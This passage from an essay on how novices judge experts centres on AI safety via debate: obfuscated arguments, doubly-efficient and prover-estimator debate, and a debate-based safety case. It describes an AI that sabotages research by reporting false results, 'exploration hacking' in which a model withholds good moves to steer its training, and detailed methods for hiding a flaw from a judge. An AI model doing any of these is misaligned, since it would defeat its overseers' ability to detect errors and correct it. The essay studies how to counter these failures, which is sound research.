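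This is better called a third kind of justification, which depends on knowing the rules of the game and what each expert stood to gain. It is not indirect argumentative justification in Goldman's sense either, because the mayor does not infer that Ford knows more than Evans. Levy allows for something similar in a footnote, and the debate game turns his remark into a procedure. He says that deciding between two rival answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer from scratch, because the adjudicator can build on whatever the rivals agree about.

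The game also answers part of Levy's objection to Goldman. Levy expects polished debaters to outshine genuine experts in front of a novice, but a debater's polish does not change the thickness of a steel bar. However, the mayor now has to know that the four premises hold, and Levy can ask how a novice would find that out. The mayor would need some knowledge of engineers to tell whether Evans is good enough for his defeat to count as evidence, or whether he and Ford rely on the same faulty handbook.

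Hidden interests are no easier to detect. Levy mentions that the tobacco industry spent heavily on research, partly to cultivate friendly experts and partly to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

So the game moves Levy's objection from the experts' claims to the premises. This is still progress, because the mayor can make some of the premises more likely to be true. Although he cannot work out the strength of a bar, he can word the question, set the fees and keep the engineers from talking privately. Levy would rather improve institutions than give novices advice. He compares the task to the creation of trade associations and stock exchanges, which helped buyers and sellers who no longer knew one another personally. A public body that ran debates under published rules might similarly help experts and novices. Most people would have to trust that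 body, since few could check its rules.

### What the game leaves out

The debate game uses only two of Goldman's five sources of evidence, arguments and interests, and it reverses his advice to prefer the unbiased expert. It works best if both experts are strongly biased in opposite directions, because a neutral engineer might not bother to look for a single rusted bar. Goldman worries about the witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, since her reputation depends on giving strong testimony each time. She would be a good choice in a debate game, provided that the other side hired someone equally keen to win.

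The game ignores how many experts agree with each side, as well as the experts' credentials and track records. If a hundred engineers agree with Evans, the mayor still measures bar 17, and their agreement gives him no reason to doubt the result if he is certain of all four premises. He will seldom be that certain, so he can use this other evidence to check the premises. Other engineers may suggest an answer that neither Evans nor Ford defends, or question a handbook figure that both accept. Credentials and track records help him judge whether an expert would have found the winning reply. He should look most carefully at the loser's record, because Ford's victory is weak evidence that Ford is right if Evans loses every argument.

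American courts combine expert agreement with debate in a similar way. As Goldman explains, from 1923 to 1993 courts tested scientific testimony by whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with a combination of criteria, which still include general acceptance and peer review. A judge therefore considers what other experts think when deciding whether to admit a witness's testimony, and the two sides argue in front of the jury only after that decision.

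## When the honest expert cannot locate the flaw

Suppose Ford is right that the bridge is unsafe, but she loses the debate. She may have overlooked a winning reply that she might have found with better training. Or finding that reply may have required more computation than anyone could carry out, so no training would have helped. Either way, the honest expert fails to play optimally, and the mayor keeps an unsafe bridge open.

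### Winning replies that the expert has not learned

Language models can now act as the prover, so researchers can measure how far a capable expert falls short of optimal play. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models true claims and asked them to convince a verifier program. In one type of task, the model has to show that two networks differ by more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was, much as the drinker did with his two bottles of wine.

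Forty of the tasks required a conversation of several rounds. Before including a task, the researchers gave a strong model the solution method and checked that it could finish the proof within ten minutes. So every task had a winning line of play that a model could carry out in the time allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, working without advice, managed it in only 9 of the 40. The researchers then added different kinds of advice to its instructions:

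| Advice | Tasks passed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final answer | 14 |
| A general direction for problems of this type | 9 |
| How this particular task was constructed, and a strategy for it | 22 |

The general direction reduced the number of tasks in which the model chose an unsuitable method from 24 to 18. But the number in which it had roughly the right method and still failed rose from 7 to 13, so it passed no more tasks than before. Even without advice, many of its mistakes were practical ones in following the protocol or managing its time and tools. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model from the same family, averaged 21 out of 40 without advice, about as many as Terra passed with an expert's help.

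A verifier who questioned Terra alone would have rejected most of these true claims. He would not have believed anything false, because a failed proof leaves the question open. The same weakness is more harmful in a debate, because one side has to win. If the honest expert loses from a winning position, the judge accepts the false answer.

More learning can narrow this gap. Shu and colleagues had Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at the abstract tasks, then gave the guide to Terra before 48 practical tasks, such as proving a piece of software correct. Terra passed 51 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent when its guide was not based on any such attempts.

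How much learning would be enough? Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, answer this for one imagined use of AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debates to make it honest, and has to defend four claims:

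1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which both play their best strategies most of the time.
2. Close to that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small while the system is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many mistakes.

This standard is weaker than perfect play because the debaters may sometimes miss the best reply, as long as a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster. The mayor could not accept it for one decision about a bridge, but he might accept it for a thousand decisions about potholes.

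Buhl and colleagues expect that models will generally approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play. But training can reward only the moves a model tries. A model might avoid certain good counterarguments so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Similarly, the mayor can't distinguish an engineer who keeps a winning reply to herself from one who never thought of it.

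The company therefore needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from moves they have not tried. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this kind. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it was probably not passing up much reward. They do not think a developer could currently make a strong case for safety along these lines.

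They also require that honesty be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power. Training cannot make up for rules that fail this requirement, because the honest debater would need replies that no real debater could find.

### The physics debates of 2020

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were recruited online. They had passed a test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debated problems were hard for them.

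Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate to counter several tactics that dishonest debaters used. A debater could steer the conversation away from his weak points, so the new rules made both sides state definite claims and then continue with a single disputed one. A debater could also use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had read the debate only up to the point where the phrase appeared, about its meaning.

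But they found no rule that would stop what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument has many steps and reaches a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Neither debater knows which step contains the fatal mistake, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Alice can hide a mistake without understanding it. She picks a related claim that would support the false answer she has to defend. The claim should sound like something an honest expert would say, and she should not know whether it is true. She then asserts both the claim and that her answer follows from it. At least one of these assertions must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. She defends each assertion in the same way, with further claims that neither she nor Bob can settle.

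A version in formal logic shows how well this can hide a mistake. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. Alice asserts:

- A
- if A, then F

If A is false, her first assertion is false. If A is true, her second is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob has an even chance of guessing which.

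Alice can split any assertion X again by choosing a new uncertain statement B and asserting:

- if B, then X
- if "if B, then X" is true, then X

If X is true, both of these are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of assertions, but only one is ever false. After 20 rounds, Alice has made 1,048,576 assertions, and as far as Bob knows, each is equally likely to be the false one.

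A judge would probably distrust an argument that looked like this. The physics arguments were more natural, and Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could construct one for every question they had studied. They saw no easy way to find the mistakes without examining every step, but they had not systematically tested whether other physicists could do better. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tricks. The debates are therefore good evidence that people can build such arguments, but not of how often the arguments would defeat a well-prepared opponent.

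### A number that nobody can factor

A mathematician can prove that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding any of its factors. For example, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. Its factors, 7 and 13, don't appear in the calculation.

Anyone can factor 91, so a dishonest expert needs a much larger number. Even a 270-digit number can be factored. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of one, which Weis found on 19 September with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 30 years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, estimates that a 309-digit number would take about 30 times as much work.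 A large company could do this, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have since made numbers of this size cheaper to attack.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is a safer choice for Alice. By the website's estimate, factoring it with the best known method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 270-digit number, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Nobody had publicly factored it by 1 December 2026. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the November rumours of AI breaking RSA encryption, which relies on such numbers, were false. The discovery behind them concerned a different kind of encryption.

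Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. She divides this range into a million equal intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of these million claims is false. Bob has run a quick primality test and knows that the number is composite, but he doesn't know which interval to challenge.

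If Bob picks an interval at random, he has about one chance in a million of being right. Even a correct guess would not win, because each interval contains around 10³⁰² numbers. Alice would split it again, and Bob would have to guess again. The judge can check only a single division, so Bob has to narrow the search to the factor itself.

When Alice miscounted the primes below 64, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the mistake. If he could reliably choose the correct half here, he could find the factor in only about 1,024 choices, so locating the flaw is as hard as factoring the number. Alice had almost nothing to do, because she could divide the range into intervals without knowing what was in them.

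This is consistent with the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and such a Bob could factor the number. The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. If someone found a fast method, Bob could point to the right interval, and Alice would have to hide her lie behind some other problem.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an illustration and don't think it would defeat debate in practice. Bob could show the judge his proof, which consists of about two thousand squarings that any computer can repeat. He could also explain that factoring is much harder than checking this proof. Someone would probably have found a mistake in the proof if there were one, but the failure to find a factor isn't evidence that none exists. Bob's difficulty becomes serious when his own argument is also long.

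### Why "there is a flaw somewhere" does not win

Suppose Bob's argument for the true answer has a million steps, all of them correct. Alice cannot find a mistake in it, so she says that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which, just as Bob has said about her argument.

The judge picks a thousand of Alice's million steps at random and finds them all correct. That would certainly happen if her argument were sound, and it would happen 99.9 per cent of the time if it contained a single flaw. By Bayes's rule, a judge who started out undecided should remain almost undecided. He would have to check half a million steps to have an even chance of finding a single flaw.

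If the judge rules for whoever claims there is a hidden flaw, Alice can defeat any long honest argument. If he ignores the objection, she can win with any obfuscated argument. Buhl and colleagues describe the tactic as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, since neither side can point to a mistake in the other's argument. A draw is enough for Alice if she only wants to keep the judge from learning the truth.

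Alice can also spread her doubts across many steps. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest physics arguments, and less than half of each came to around 30 steps. The debaters never disagreed much about a single final step. At most, one side was nearly certain of it and the other put it at 96 per cent. But if an argument has 60 steps and Alice grants each a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 are right is only 55 per cent. To side with Bob, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

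Researchers looked for signs that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Nobody believes the conclusion of an obfuscated argument because of the argument itself, but the same is often true of an honest expert's argument. A physicist may see the answer to a problem at once because she has solved hundreds of similar ones, yet to convince a layperson she has to build a chain of small steps that she never used herself. The judge also cannot simply distrust long arguments that fail if any one step fails, because many honest arguments have the same structure.

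Bob might instead try to show that nobody could be expected to find a mistake in an argument like Alice's. This works for factoring, which is famously difficult. In physics, his only reason may be that this way of approaching a problem tends to get messy, as one reply in the online discussion of the debates put it. He may well be right, but his evidence is years of experience that he can't lay out for the judge.

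Another suggestion in that discussion was to have each debater write out a complete argument in advance, which the other could then quote. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge could have someone check every step of an argument that short, and would not need a complicated debate.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough for him to find a single mistake or robust enough that only many mistakes could make its conclusion false. If the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, those that a prover can establish with a single message to a verifier who tosses coins. MA is probably no larger than NP, so in this setting debate would lose its advantage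 over a written proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recovers part of that advantage with rules that make Alice lose when neither side can find the flaw, though some sound arguments lose too.

The novice loses a great deal under this limit. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can justify that confidence to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Goldman's novice could not follow the experts' esoteric reasons, and the debate game was supposed to make that unnecessary. It does so only if someone can break those reasons down into simple steps and the honest expert can still locate a flaw among them.

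### Long reports and long proofs

Evans might use a 900-page computer analysis of the bridge against Ford in a similar way. Ford has inspected hundreds of bridges, and the way this one sags under a lorry convinces her it is unsafe. Evans asks her which page of the analysis is wrong, and she can't tell him. The mayor knows a jealous rival could make the same vague complaint about a good analysis.

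Ford is still better off than Bob in some ways. The intervals in the factoring example all look alike to Bob, but an experienced engineer usually has some idea which assumptions are likely to be wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation* makes this point about software, noting that a reviewer who cannot find a bug by reading the code may still be able to guess where bugs are likely. Ford may also find the mistake if the mayor gives her six months and an assistant, whereas Bob would need a trillion GPU-years.

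Bob has a proof that Alice's conclusion is false, but Ford has only a strong suspicion. A referee who distrusts a 500-page mathematical proof but can't find a gap in it is in Ford's position. Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years, and Kempe's argument that four colours are enough for any flat map is an example. But the theorem is true, so a referee who had inferred from a bad feeling about the proof that the theorem was false would have been wrong.

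Unlike the judge of a debate, referees and mayors can also decline to declare a winner. A journal can return a proof and ask for a clearer one without judging whether the theorem is true. The mayor can close the bridge to lorries until Evans produces an analysis that Ford can check, but if Evans was right, the lorries will have taken a longer route unnecessarily.

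## Debate protocols for experts with limited computing power

Bob loses the factoring debate because finding the flaw would take him about a trillion GPU-years of computation. Theorists have therefore looked for rules under which the honest side can win with little more work than the task itself requires. One approach comes from the practical problem of checking work that someone has paid a stranger's computer to do.

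### Two servers and a referee

In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) imagine a client who pays several servers to run a program that is too long for her own machine. If they all return the same result, she accepts it. If they disagree, she acts as referee and can find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if she doesn't know which one.

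Take two servers and a program of 1,024 steps. Both start from the same state, meaning the complete contents of the machine's memory, but they report different final states. The client asks each for its state after step 512. If the two answers match, that state must be correct, because one of the servers is honest, so the mistake lies in the second half. If the answers differ, she searches the first half. Here is the search when the servers part at step 700:

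| Round | States match after step | States differ after step | Client asks about step | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 512 | same |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 768 | different |
| 3 | 512 | 768 | 640 | same |
| 4 | 640 | 768 | 704 | different |
| 5 | 640 | 704 | 672 | same |
| 6 | 672 | 704 | 688 | same |
| 7 | 688 | 704 | 696 | same |
| 8 | 696 | 704 | 700 | different |
| 9 | 696 | 700 | 698 | same |
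| 10 | 698 | 700 | 699 | same |

The client now has a state after step 699 that both servers accept. She runs step 700 herself and sees which server got it wrong. A program of a billion steps would need 30 rounds.

A state can fill gigabytes, so each server instead sends a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint computed so that finding two states with the same one is infeasible. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the final stage, in which the referee asks for a log of what the disputed step did to the memory and uses it to carry out that step from the agreed fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers.

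The honest server has run the whole program, so it can supply the correct state after any step, which allows the halving to narrow the dispute to a single step. In the factoring debate, Bob had no such record of Alice's million intervals. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the two-server idea to judging the quality of models whose workings the learner cannot inspect, with help from two competing provers, one of them honest.

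### Arguments written out in full

Some steps in an argument need human judgement, which a client can't get from her laptop. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying an expert to read every sentence is also expensive. They asked whether two debaters could reduce that reading to about a sentence.

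A debate is *doubly-efficient* if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater must be able to win within this limit even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument, with its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results on which it depends.
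3. The judge reads that step and those results, and decides whether the step is right.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the argument himself. If every step is right, he has no error to point out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of debate settles any question that a fixed procedure of T steps could settle, where a step may involve asking a person a question. The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

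In a variant for procedures that need little memory, Alice doesn't write out the whole argument. Instead, the two debaters repeatedly halve the dispute, as in the argument for PSPACE. The honest debater in the PSPACE argument might have to follow a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but in this variant either debater can run the whole procedure.

The constant covers only questions that need human judgement. The total amount the judge reads still grows logarithmically, as does the count in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Debate is efficient with your time*.

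### When people give different answers

Because people's answers vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second theorem, in which each question has some probability of getting a yes.

Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the instructions, Alice must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to three quarters.

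If Bob doesn't object, the review needs a yes or a no to continue. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two, and drop the whole-number part of the sum. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the step counts as a yes. The result is random if either of them chose at random, so a dishonest debater cannot control it.

In this version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the protocol widens this gap.

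The number of judgements depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a yes on every question shifts by up to one percentage point, the chance that the final answer is yes shifts by less than K points. A procedure that picks one study at random and asks one person about it has a K of about 1. A procedure that says yes only if 100 separate judgements all come out yes has a K of at least 47. If each judgement is yes 99.7 per cent of the time, the final answer is yes 74 per cent of the time, but if each is yes 98.7 per cent of the time, that falls to 27 per cent.

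The judge needs a number of answers proportional to K², so the second procedure takes over 2,000 times as many as the first. With the constants in the published protocol, even the first would require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to a single question, because he has to measure opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow as the argument gets longer, but it may still be far too large to use.

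### The price of writing everything down

These rules defeat Alice's trick with RSA-2048. To claim that the number is prime because nothing divides it, she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which she can't do. Bob can write out his short proof that the number is composite, and Alice can't name a mistake in it.

The same rule excludes many honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the debaters must be able to write out polynomial-length reasoning that people could check from beginning to end if they took enough care. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this a significant sacrifice. A programmer defending her code would have to supply documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism. The debaters must also predict very accurately how people would judge any step, which may be more than they can do.

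Doubly-efficient debate is open to Barnes and Christiano's objection to written-out arguments, since it doesn't let a novice check anything they couldn't already check with unlimited patience. It reduces the work of checking, which matters when a judge would otherwise have to read 10,000 clauses but has time for only one.

### Putting numbers on a doubt

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a game that goes back to splitting claims, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. Bob no longer has to say where the mistake is. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find fault with his numbers. The first version had an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired. In the corrected version of July 2026, the game goes like this:

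1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob says how probable a yes is. Alice has a better chance of a small starting reward the closer his figure is to her answer.
2. Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob says how probable each subclaim is and how they hang together, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
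4. The judge works out what these new figures imply for the claim itself. If this differs from the figure Bob gave before, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two return to step 2 with that as the claim.
6. When the claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains if Bob's figure was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other.

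Whatever Alice gains after the start, Bob loses. The rewards also grow from round to round.

Alice can try her factoring trick again on RSA-2048, claiming that each of ten intervals contains no factor. Bob knows that the number is composite, so he puts the probability that it is prime at zero, but he has no idea where the factor is. He therefore says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true.

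Alice now has to pick an interval and say which way Bob's 90 per cent is wrong. If, as far as she can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten, these are her prospects in percentage points:

| Alice says that 90% is | No factor there (9 cases in 10) | Factor there (1 case in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | gains 10 | loses 90 | 0 |
| Too high | loses 10 | gains 90 | 0 |

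She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. She has to split the interval she picked into ten again, because each interval is still far too long for the judge to search. Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the factor is in the interval she picked, so he gives each of the ten smaller ones a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. She has still gained nothing on average after about 308 rounds, when they reach a single number and the judge checks it with one division. She has also missed the starting reward, which she would have been certain to get by saying that the number was composite.

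Bob has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he gave each of the ten intervals a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten were would be 35 per cent. That would contradict his original figure of zero, and Alice could collect by saying that zero was too low.

### Why a suitable Bob exists

It is easy to see which numbers Bob should give in the factoring example, but not for an arbitrary argument. Most of the work in *Avoiding Obfuscation* goes into proving that suitable numbers always exist and that Bob can compute them with limited computing power.

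The proof begins with a Bob who thinks all combinations of answers are equally likely. If a simple test, using only Alice's own abilities, can tell his probabilities from the true answers on average, the proof adjusts his probabilities to weaken that test. This repeats until no such test remains, and the number of adjustments has a limit that doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. Alice then can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, so she can't reliably say which way they are wrong.

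Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to train or hire one. He also needs more computing power than Alice. If she splits each claim into q subclaims, the bound on his work contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so she has to keep the number of subclaims small.

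The proof that an honest Alice can win is simpler. She always tells the truth and focuses on whichever of Bob's figures is furthest from it. If he lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until the judge checks the last subclaim, or return to the truth earlier and contradict himself. Because the rewards grow, she then gains more than she has lost. This works only if Bob can't return to the truth in small steps with almost no penalty.

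### Stable and unstable arguments

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if small errors in the estimates for the subclaims grow by at most a factor of ρ in the estimate for the claim itself. For example, if the estimate for each subclaim is off by at most 5 percentage points, the estimate for the claim is off by at most 5ρ points, however the errors combine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation* gives the example of a body of research in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. Suppose there are twelve studies, eight in favour and four against, and Alice claims that most are in favour. Her claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong together. If Bob's probability for each of the eight is off by 5 percentage points, his errors add up to 40 points, but because the claim fails only when two studies are wrong together, he can lower its probability by at most 20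 points. That is four times his error on each study, so the split is 4-stable.

A mathematical proof with twelve steps is different, because one wrong step invalidates it. Bob can claim that each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right and that no two steps would ever fail together. The chances of failure then add up to 60 per cent, so a correct proof looks more likely wrong than right. The proof is 12-stable, the worst possible result for twelve subclaims.

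| Alice's claim | What overturns it | ρ | Largest error about the claim if Bob is off by 5 points on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of twelve studies favour the drug (eight do) | Two mistakes together | 4 | 20 points |
| A proof with twelve steps is correct | One mistake | 12 | 60 points |

The difference grows with every round. If Alice splits each claim into twelve and does so five times, the full argument contains 248,832 elementary claims. With ρ = 4 at every stage, the judge needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates before he can tell from the scores whether she tends to tell the truth. With ρ = 12, he needs on the order of 12⁵ = 248,832 debates, so he could check every elementary claim instead.

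Unstable arguments hurt Alice when she is honest. She gains almost nothing from them when she lies, because Bob can still find estimates that she can't beat on average. Suppose the rules are set for ρ = 4, with rewards that quadruple each round, and she defends the correct twelve-step proof. Bob rates the proof at 40 per cent and each step at 95 per cent. These estimates are consistent with each other, so she gains nothing by comparing them. If each step rests on twelve smaller ones, he can spread his error again, to less than half a percentage point on each. By then he has lost less from the lie than it saved him at the start. With more rounds, her score for telling the truth becomes hard to distinguish from a liar's.

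The protocol therefore rejects some true claims. The theorem also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim that could come up in her argument. Whichever answer is right must have a proof in steps that people could check, though she never has to write it out. The guarantee applies to averages over many questions and does not make the answer to any one of them certain.

Bob must have access to the same knowledge as Alice. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two debaters are the same or similar, and that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against. In the factoring example, she could pick the interval containing the factor, say that 90 per cent was too high, and gain 90 points.

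### How often honest experts have stable arguments

Elizabeth Barnes, who ran the 2020 physics debates with Christiano, admired the theorem but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the problem was how to tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, since a judge can already avoid being deceived by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. She read the 2025 version as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all of its steps. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so it no longer excludes such proofs outright, but it saves the judge little work on them.

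She hopes that honest experts can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She says her own debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed independent evidence as the source of stability. They borrowed a method from John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them and taking majority votes. If three pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if all three come from one source.

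Goldman's problem with the surveyor who repeats what Adams says also arises within a single expert's argument when its pieces of evidence aren't independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, whose author disclaims expertise in debate protocols, points out that the judge can't establish independence by asking the questions the 2025 protocol allows. Brown-Cohen and Irving had raised the difficulty themselves, asking whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

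### What is still missing

Irving worked on the protocol at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists research problems based on the 2025 version, including several gaps in the protocol.

One problem is the loss of counterarguments. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, Bob could answer the point about the passport by mentioning the express service. As an estimator, he can lower a probability, but he can't tell the judge why. AISI would like a protocol that restores replies and cross-examination without allowing obfuscation again.

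Most real arguments also contain at least one unstable point. Before an expert presents her evidence, she usually has to explain what the question means, and if she gets that wrong, her evidence cannot support the conclusion. The theorem assumes that everybody, including Bob, knows these points. AISI considers this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language and suspects that accidental mistakes at such points do less harm than deliberate ones, but nobody has proved this.

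AISI also asks whether Alice could manage with less accurate estimates and Bob with less computing power. Alice needs accurate estimates because she has to know which of Bob's figures has the largest error. AISI expects that finding Bob will take exponential time in general, unless someone identifies reasonable assumptions that make it easier.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the one attempt to train language models on the full protocol, which made little progress. The experiment used small models with one to eight billion parameters, a larger model as judge, and questions about passages several thousand words long. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50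 per cent.

Guan and Hou say this failure doesn't refute the theory. They attribute it to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and what models learn in training. Their evidence for that is weak, because models that can't split a claim into relevant parts never reach the situation the theorem describes. They also didn't test the protocol on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it is still unknown whether it stops obfuscation in practice.

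### Ledgers, bridges and matters of taste

Doubly-efficient debate suits disputes between human experts about work that leaves a complete record, such as a company's accounts. An accountant who has been through the ledger can name the false entry, and a judge who knows nothing about accounting can compare it with the receipt. But the honest side has to go through the whole ledger first. Ford would have to rework all 900 pages of Evans's analysis of the bridge to use this method against it.

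Prover-estimator debate requires less of her. She can give each chapter a probability, and Evans then has to say which of her figures is wrong. If the analysis contains a flaw that he can't locate either, he has no good way to choose. The protocol also helps with the jealous rival, whose vague complaints the mayor couldn't tell from Ford's. If the rival rates sound chapters at 60 per cent out of spite, Evans can win by picking one of them and narrowing the dispute to something the mayor can check.

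Evans's claim that the bridge is safe may still be too fragile to defend in this way, because it requires all 40 bars to be strong enough. If Ford says that each bar has a 1 per cent chance of being too weak, and that no two would be weak together, her estimates imply a 40 per cent chance that the bridge is unsafe, even if it is actually safe. If the designers had built it to stand with any five bars missing, at least six would have to fail together, and the same doubt about each bar would imply less than a 7 per cent chance that the bridge is unsafe. Engineers build in spare strength for other reasons, but it also makes a bridge's safety easier to defend.

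In this game, telling the truth earns a higher score only on average. The mayor has only one bridge to decide about, so the score is an unreliable clue. A town that hired the same engineers for hundreds of inspections could pay them based on their scores over the years.

Some of what experts know may not break down into independent pieces. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A mathematician who has not seen the book can often guess, because she knows which proofs are natural. A dishonest debater can describe an equally correct proof that no textbook author would choose. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

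## Random spot checks and unpredictable questions

Every form of debate needs a second expert to look for mistakes in what the first one says. A novice with only one expert can look for mistakes himself by checking a few of her statements at random.

Suppose a charity reports that it delivered 10,000 food parcels and gives a donor the list of addresses. The donor picks addresses at random and asks the people there whether their parcel came. If a fraction e of the entries are false, a single check misses them with probability 1 − e. The checks are independent, so the probability that k of them all miss is

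(1 − e)ᵏ

If a charity invented 5 per cent of the parcel deliveries on its list, the chance that 59 random checks all miss the false entries is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 59 checks would be enough for ten million parcels too. But if only one entry in a list of 10,000 is false, 59 checks find it about once in 170 tries.

| False entries | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
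|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 29,956 |

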